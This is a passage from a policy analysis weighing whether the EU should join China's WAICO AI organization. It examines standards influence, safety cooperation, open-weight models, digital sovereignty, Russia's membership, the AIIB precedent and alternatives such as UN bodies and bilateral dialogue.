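China may also want to divide the EU and the United States. EU membership would anger American officials, and even a public debate about joining could cause friction within Pax Silica. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial. China has said repeatedly that countries should not have to choose sides, but it would say so even if it only wanted more customers. It has also done little in public to persuade Europe to join WAICO.

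China could benefit from approaching the EU even if it expected a refusal. Asking in private carries little risk, and if the press finds out, China looks open while the EU has to explain its reluctance. An offer in October would therefore not show that China thought the EU was likely to accept.

The EU would have some bargaining power because its membership would be valuable to China. It could ask for a clause that protects the AI Act, explicit language on human rights, or more than one vote. But China could not grant these alone, because 37 other countries have signed the same text.

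### Influence over the rules

No European government or EU institution is known to have argued publicly for joining WAICO, so the case for membership has to draw on more general arguments for working with China on AI. Many of these come from Europeans quoted in Chinese state media. These outlets choose whom to quote and have little reason to print objections, though the views they quote may well be sincere.

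Charles Michel, a former president of the European Council, told a forum in Brussels in June that the EU and China needed "multilateral and bilateral frameworks" to exchange views, reduce risks and manage competition. The state newspaper China Daily reported his remarks in *Collaboration seen as key to shaping the future of AI* (2026). Michel now teaches at the China Europe International Business School (CEIBS), which hosted the forum.

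Jens Eskelund, president of the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, fears that two parallel sets of AI standards will emerge, which would raise companies' costs and limit where they can sell. A manufacturer of AI-equipped machines, for instance, might have to test each product twice. His article, *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance* (2026), also appeared in state media, in Beijing Review.

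Neither Michel nor Eskelund mentions WAICO in these remarks, but their reasoning can be extended to it. If WAICO starts to recommend standards, the EU could push as a member for ones that resemble its own. It could also offer model laws and trained officials to the other members, many of which have not yet settled on an approach to AI. The EU also has reason to worry about how much influence it would have outside WAICO. Hárs thinks that delays to the AI Act have weakened its appeal as a model for other countries. In the summer of 2026 the EU postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

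The main weakness of this argument is that the EU would probably be outnumbered. Many members depend on Chinese loans, equipment or training, so they would have little reason to side with the EU in a dispute with China. European experts could still improve uncontroversial technical texts. But Eskelund recommends doing this work in ISO and the IEC, the main international standards bodies. Europeans and Chinese already draft AI standards together there, so the EU does not need WAICO for this work.

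### A channel on AI safety

Safety is a stronger reason to work with China. A UN scientific panel, as summarized by Tanner and colleagues, found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. An international agreement on the most powerful models would therefore be badly incomplete without China. The EU can regulate Chinese models on its own market, but an attacker outside the EU can ignore the AI Act and use one against a European hospital.

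Max Stauffer, who runs the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Swiss think tank, wants China and Europe to exchange more data on AI-enabled cyberattacks and incidents involving autonomous agents. Bernd Holznagel, a law professor at the University of Münster, calls for legal cooperation on questions such as who is responsible when an AI system makes a mistake. China Economic Net, another state outlet, quoted both in *European Experts Look to China for Stronger Cooperation on AI Governance* (2026).

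The EU and China also share some common ground on testing. In July China called for global standards and a system for assessing the risks of large AI models. Blablová points to studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safety rules, than comparable Western ones. She argues that if WAICO encouraged stricter testing, AI would become safer worldwide as more countries adopted Chinese models. Europe would benefit whether or not the EU was a member.

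WAICO would be a poor place for the most sensitive part of this work. A useful incident report may describe a flaw that attackers can still exploit, and the EU would not want to share such a report with a group that includes Russia and Iran. The United States, which has most of the computing power, would be absent. Stauffer's proposal would work better as a direct arrangement between European and Chinese agencies.

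### Open models and dependence on the United States

Chinese companies release many of their best models as open weights, so anyone can download a model, run it on their own computers and adapt it. American companies mostly keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Chinese models are often free or very cheap, as Quartz (2026) notes. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Moonshot said this would make it the world's largest open model, according to Ng and Chan.

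Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, told China Economic Net that these models offer an important alternative for European countries that have no frontier models of their own and rely heavily on American technology. She also thought they could reduce Europe's exposure to American restrictions. The US order in June that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's latest models strengthens this argument, because no government can switch off a model that a European company has already downloaded.

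But this is a reason to use Chinese models, which Europeans can do without joining WAICO. An action plan that Chinese government departments issued at the Shanghai conference includes joint open-source communities and better access to computing power, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Nothing suggests that either will be open only to WAICO members.

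Membership could become more useful if China later reserved its best models for WAICO members. Even without such a restriction, the supply of open models may not last. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told CEIAS that open weights spread Chinese technology quickly but leave developers little power to charge for it, while fierce competition squeezes their profits. Developers might respond by keeping future models closed, but since their aim would be to earn more, they would probably still sell to Europeans.

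A free model can also be expensive to run. Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, a common format, Kimi K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory just to load, roughly the capacity of ten Nvidia H200 chips. Most European users would run it on American hardware. Europe's own developers also rely on American chips. The French company Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia processors to train the preview of its Large 4 model, according to EconoTimes. Chinese models can therefore make Europe less dependent on American models, but they do little to reduce its dependence on American chips.

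Chinese models also carry political risks. The advocacy group Human Rights in China warned in its July digital rights report (HRIC (2026)) that these models still reflect political and ideological restrictions, which could influence AI systems abroad. A European developer can retrain an open model to remove some of this bias, but may not know whether any remains. American companies and politicians also accuse Chinese developers of illicit "distillation", or training a model on a rival's outputs. Beijing calls the accusation groundless. If Washington acted on it, European companies that relied on the models could be affected.

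The broader argument is that closer ties with China would make the EU less dependent on the United States. Wang Hong, the president of CEIBS, told China Daily that China and Europe both reject the idea that a single "technological hegemon" should define how AI develops. Blablová, who has no connection with Chinese state media, says that erratic American policy might make China seem a more stable and predictable partner.

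That impression may not last, because China also uses exports as leverage. Depending on China could be risky even if it is more predictable than Washington. In 2025, China's licensing rules for rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for motors and electronics, stopped some production lines at European car suppliers.

The EU's own plans address the problem more directly. It wants to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres, with up to €10 billion in public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. It expects to choose the builders in early 2027, and operations should start within 18 months of that. Many of the chips will probably be American, at least at first, but Europeans would control the centres. WAICO has not offered the EU anything comparable.

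### China's doctrine of digital sovereignty

The main objection of principle concerns the ideas China brings to WAICO. In July, China submitted a paper on cyber governance to a new UN forum on the security of information technology. *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) presents respect for digital sovereignty as the next step after cyber sovereignty, China's older principle that each state should govern the internet within its borders.

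The EU could accept much of what China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks for in *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026). The paper defines digital sovereignty as each country's right to choose its own path in digital technology and its own AI products, and adds that "No country should be forced to take sides." The EU relies on a similar idea when it defends its digital laws against American pressure, although the term usually means something different in EU debate.

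China also writes that no country should "unilaterally impose rules on others", which is more awkward for the EU. China probably has American export controls in mind, but a critic could say that the AI Act imposes rules on others too, because it also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe. A Chinese diplomat could quote the principle against the EU at a WAICO meeting.

Chinese scholars defend the doctrine as a way to protect diversity. Henan government's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026) quotes one, Xin, as saying that efforts to align AI with human values should deal with universal technical risks but respect cultural differences. This argument is reasonable when applied to questions such as how a chatbot should discuss religion, but much less convincing when a government uses cultural difference to justify censoring its critics.

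The position paper never mentions human rights. It asks states not to interfere in each other's internal affairs and says that private-sector governance should not replace state governance. Caster concludes that, in practice, China's approach means deferring to state control of information and accepting authoritarian technology as a legitimate alternative to systems that protect rights.

It is less clear how far this objection applies to WAICO. The position paper does not mention the organization either. Stanciuc calls digital sovereignty the doctrine underlying WAICO, which is plausible because the same government promoted both. But Chinese sources have attributed to WAICO's members the principle of sovereign equality, an ordinary principle of international law under which states have the same legal status. A government can accept that principle without agreeing that other states may use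 AI however they like within their borders.

Officials have also said almost nothing about human rights when discussing WAICO. Hárs found that only a reference to the "safe use of AI" came close, and thought it a stretch to read human rights into it. The founding agreement makes one indirect link by committing WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, which include promoting respect for human rights. European officials could cite this, but it would offer little protection, because the Charter already binds China and Russia and has not settled their disputes with the EU over human rights.

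This gap would matter in the European Parliament, which would probably have to approve membership. A delegation of its members raised human rights concerns with their hosts during a visit to China in May, according to EEAS's *European Parliament Delegation Resumes Interparliamentary Meetings in China* (2026). Many members would find it hard to vote for an AI treaty that did not mention human rights.

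### ARTICLE 19's warning and the reply

Caster's argument does not depend on WAICO having legal power, because an organization that brings governments together, trains their officials and coordinates research gradually shapes what they regard as good practice. WAICO also does not have to replace existing forums, since its members can learn China's approach in Shanghai and then promote it in more influential ones, such as the UN.

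Caster therefore wants Europe to take WAICO seriously and watch which countries follow Serbia into it. He does not discuss EU membership, but his reasoning counts against it, because if Serbia's signature gives WAICO early legitimacy, the EU's would give it far more.

Blablová replies that it might be a mistake to start by focusing on norms. She sees WAICO mostly as a way to group existing Chinese projects. Members join because it may give them access to AI, and it is still uncertain whether the announcements will lead to concrete results. On this view, Caster's warning overestimates a loosely defined aid programme.

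Blablová's reply is persuasive about what WAICO has done so far, but it only partly answers Caster, because she herself expects that norms and standards may spread as countries install Chinese infrastructure and models.

If Blablová is right, the case for joining is also weaker, because the EU would have few rules to influence from inside and does not need the training or equipment. If Caster is right, the EU would have more to influence, but it would also do more harm by giving the organization legitimacy. Membership makes most sense if WAICO writes important rules and the EU can change them, but there is little evidence yet for either condition.

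### Russia, Belarus and an untested organization

Russia and Belarus are founding members, and Russia is still at war with Ukraine, which it attacked in 2022 partly from Belarusian territory. The EU already sits with Russia in the UN and the World Trade Organization, but its involvement in both began long before the invasion, and it would lose a great deal by leaving. The EU would be freely choosing to join a new organization with Russia during the war, which would be hard to explain to Ukraine and to member states such as Poland and Estonia.

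Membership would also pose a practical difficulty, because EU sanctions prohibit Europeans from supplying Russia with much advanced technology or related technical assistance. A WAICO course on computer security or a shared computing project could conflict with those rules if Russians took part. The EU would have to check each activity or ask for exemptions, which would limit its usefulness as a member.

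Supporters of membership could answer that safety cooperation has to include adversaries, as it did when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons throughout the Cold War. But those talks dealt with specific dangers that both sides wanted to reduce, whereas China presents WAICO mainly as a source of development and technical help. The comparison would be stronger if WAICO had a defined programme on a shared danger, such as the use of AI to attack power grids.

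WAICO also has no record of decisions, projects or spending by which to judge it, and Hárs writes that it will first have to prove its worth. If the EU joined now, it would be endorsing an organization it knows little about. If it waited a year or two, it would see whether the secretariat was competent and independent, and whether members could disagree with China without losing help. The EU would probably lose little by waiting, because its procedures are too slow for it to take part in WAICO's first decisions anyway.

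### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank as a precedent

The best evidence that Europeans can influence a Chinese-led organization comes from the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). In March 2015 the United Kingdom announced it would join, and an American official complained to the *Financial Times* about Britain's "constant accommodation" of China. Within a week, Germany, France and Italy announced they would join too. Fourteen of the 28 countries then in the EU, including the UK, were among the bank's 57 founding members.

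The European governments argued that they could improve the bank's standards from inside, and the results partly support them. The bank adopted an environmental and social framework in February 2016 that resembled the World Bank's rules, and it made many of its early loans jointly with the World Bank and other established lenders. In March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it put all its business with Russia and Belarus on hold, although Russia was one of its largest shareholders.

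Yet China kept a great deal of control. With about 26% of the votes, it can block any decision that needs 75%, such as electing the president, raising more capital or changing the articles. Both presidents so far have been Chinese. Campaign groups have complained that the bank discloses too little about some of its projects, especially those it funds through other financial institutions.

Canada's experience was worse. Bob Pickard, the bank's Canadian head of communications, resigned in June 2023 and said that Communist Party members dominated it. The bank rejected the claim. Canada froze its government's activities at the bank the day he resigned and began a review, but did not withdraw. European members did not follow its example. Canada's case suggests that a member can step back from a Chinese-led organization fairly easily, but that years after joining, governments may still know little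 about how it works internally.

European membership probably explains only part of the bank's good behaviour. The bank raises money by selling bonds to international investors and wanted a top credit rating. Poor lending standards or business with a sanctioned country would have put its funding and rating at risk, so the bank might have copied the World Bank's rules and suspended lending to Russia even without European members.

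WAICO would not face the same pressure, because nothing suggests that it will borrow from investors. It also would not have shares that gave large contributors more votes. The bank's members can check a proposed loan against written rules and object if the project would, for example, flood a village without compensating its residents. A training course for regulators or a recommended way to test AI is harder to judge, and its effects may take years to appear.

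The timing also differs. The Europeans committed to the AIIB while the founders were still negotiating its articles, so they could influence the voting rules and board structure. WAICO's members have already settled its founding agreement, so the EU would be asking to change an existing organization, which is usually harder than helping to design one.

Washington might also react differently this time. In 2015 the United States lobbied its allies not to join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank but did not punish those that did. It can now withhold advanced chips and AI models, so the EU can take only limited reassurance from the mild consequences for the bank's European founders.

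### Alternatives to membership

The EU has several ways to work with China without joining WAICO, and it already uses most of them.

| Option | Is China involved? | Is the US involved? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO membership | Yes | No | Requires a treaty and endorses an untested body |
| WAICO observer status | Yes | No | No vote, and the status may not exist |
| Joint projects and standards work | Yes | In ISO and the IEC | Covers technical questions only |
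| EU-China digital dialogue | Yes | No | Meets rarely |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Yes | Yes | Cannot set binding rules |

As an observer, the EU could learn how WAICO works before deciding whether to join. A dispute from February 2026 shows what might happen if the Commission accepted such a role on its own. The Commission sent Commissioner Dubravka Šuica to the first formal meeting of the Board of Peace, which President Trump had created. According to The European Conservative's *Brussels Joins Peace Board Talks While Rejecting Membership*, a Commission spokesperson had already ruled out formal membership.

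France objected anyway, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said the Commission should never have attended the Board of Peace meeting (Jones and Genovese, 2026, *France says Commission lacks 'mandate' to join Board of Peace meeting*). The Commission replied that it had not needed the Council's approval and had told the member states' ambassadors beforehand, according to Politis' *EU Defends Participation In Trump Peace Council Amid French Objections*.

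The Commission could make the same argument about a WAICO meeting. Governments that accept the legal argument might still object on political grounds, and a European commissioner in Shanghai would give China some of the publicity it would get from EU membership. A technical official would attract less attention and could probably learn as much.

Cooperation on individual projects carries less political risk than membership. During the Shanghai conference in July, Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the committee that writes European AI standards, spoke at a forum on standardization. CEN-CENELEC (2026), the organizations behind the committee, report that he and Chinese standards officials discussed possible cooperation on testing and governance. The talks took place without any treaty, in the same week and city as WAICO's launch. They were exploratory, but they dealt with the standards that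 companies can use to comply with the AI Act, so they may matter more to the EU than anything WAICO has yet announced.

Other projects could focus on particular industries. John Higgins, chair of the International AI Governance Association, told China Economic Net that work should start with cars and telecommunications. Engineers in both industries are used to common technical standards, and a failed project would do little damage. This approach cannot settle disagreements about surveillance or free expression, and WAICO could not settle them either unless it first agreed to discuss them.

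The EU and China also have a high-level digital dialogue, in which a Commission vice-president and a Chinese vice-premier discuss AI, data and online platforms. It would be the obvious place to arrange an exchange of incident reports, because Russia and Iran do not take part. But its first two meetings were in 2020 and 2023, and AI now changes too quickly for such long gaps. The EU could propose regular expert meetings between the political ones. If China refused, that would cast doubt on how much it wanted a safety channel with Europe.

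The EU can meet both China and the United States at the UN. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all regions and presented its first annual report in July. All 193 UN member states could discuss the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, told the meeting that the world needed a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

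These two UN bodies are weak by design. The panel's leaders chose not to recommend policies because they feared this would politicize its evidence. The Global Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027, and the UN has not yet authorized any later session. Some experts who joined Tanner and colleagues in reviewing the Geneva meeting found its discussions too abstract.

The preparations for Geneva also showed why WAICO attracts members. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. If the EU offered poorer countries only rules and warnings, it would leave China to meet the demand for training and equipment. The EU could compete by paying for more of both, through the UN or directly.

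The Commission already supports a stronger UN role. The September call it joined asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify that countries follow them, and bring governments together when AI reaches dangerous levels of capability, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). About 30 countries had signed the call by early November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

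The leaders of Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, all founding members of WAICO, were among the first to sign, so they evidently still see a need for such an institution. Neither China nor the United States was on the original list. American opposition is a serious obstacle, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite it.

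The Commission could answer an approach about WAICO by asking China to support this proposal. Chinese officials say the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, so they would find it awkward to refuse. If they agreed, the EU would gain a powerful partner for an institution it helped propose, on terms it could still negotiate.
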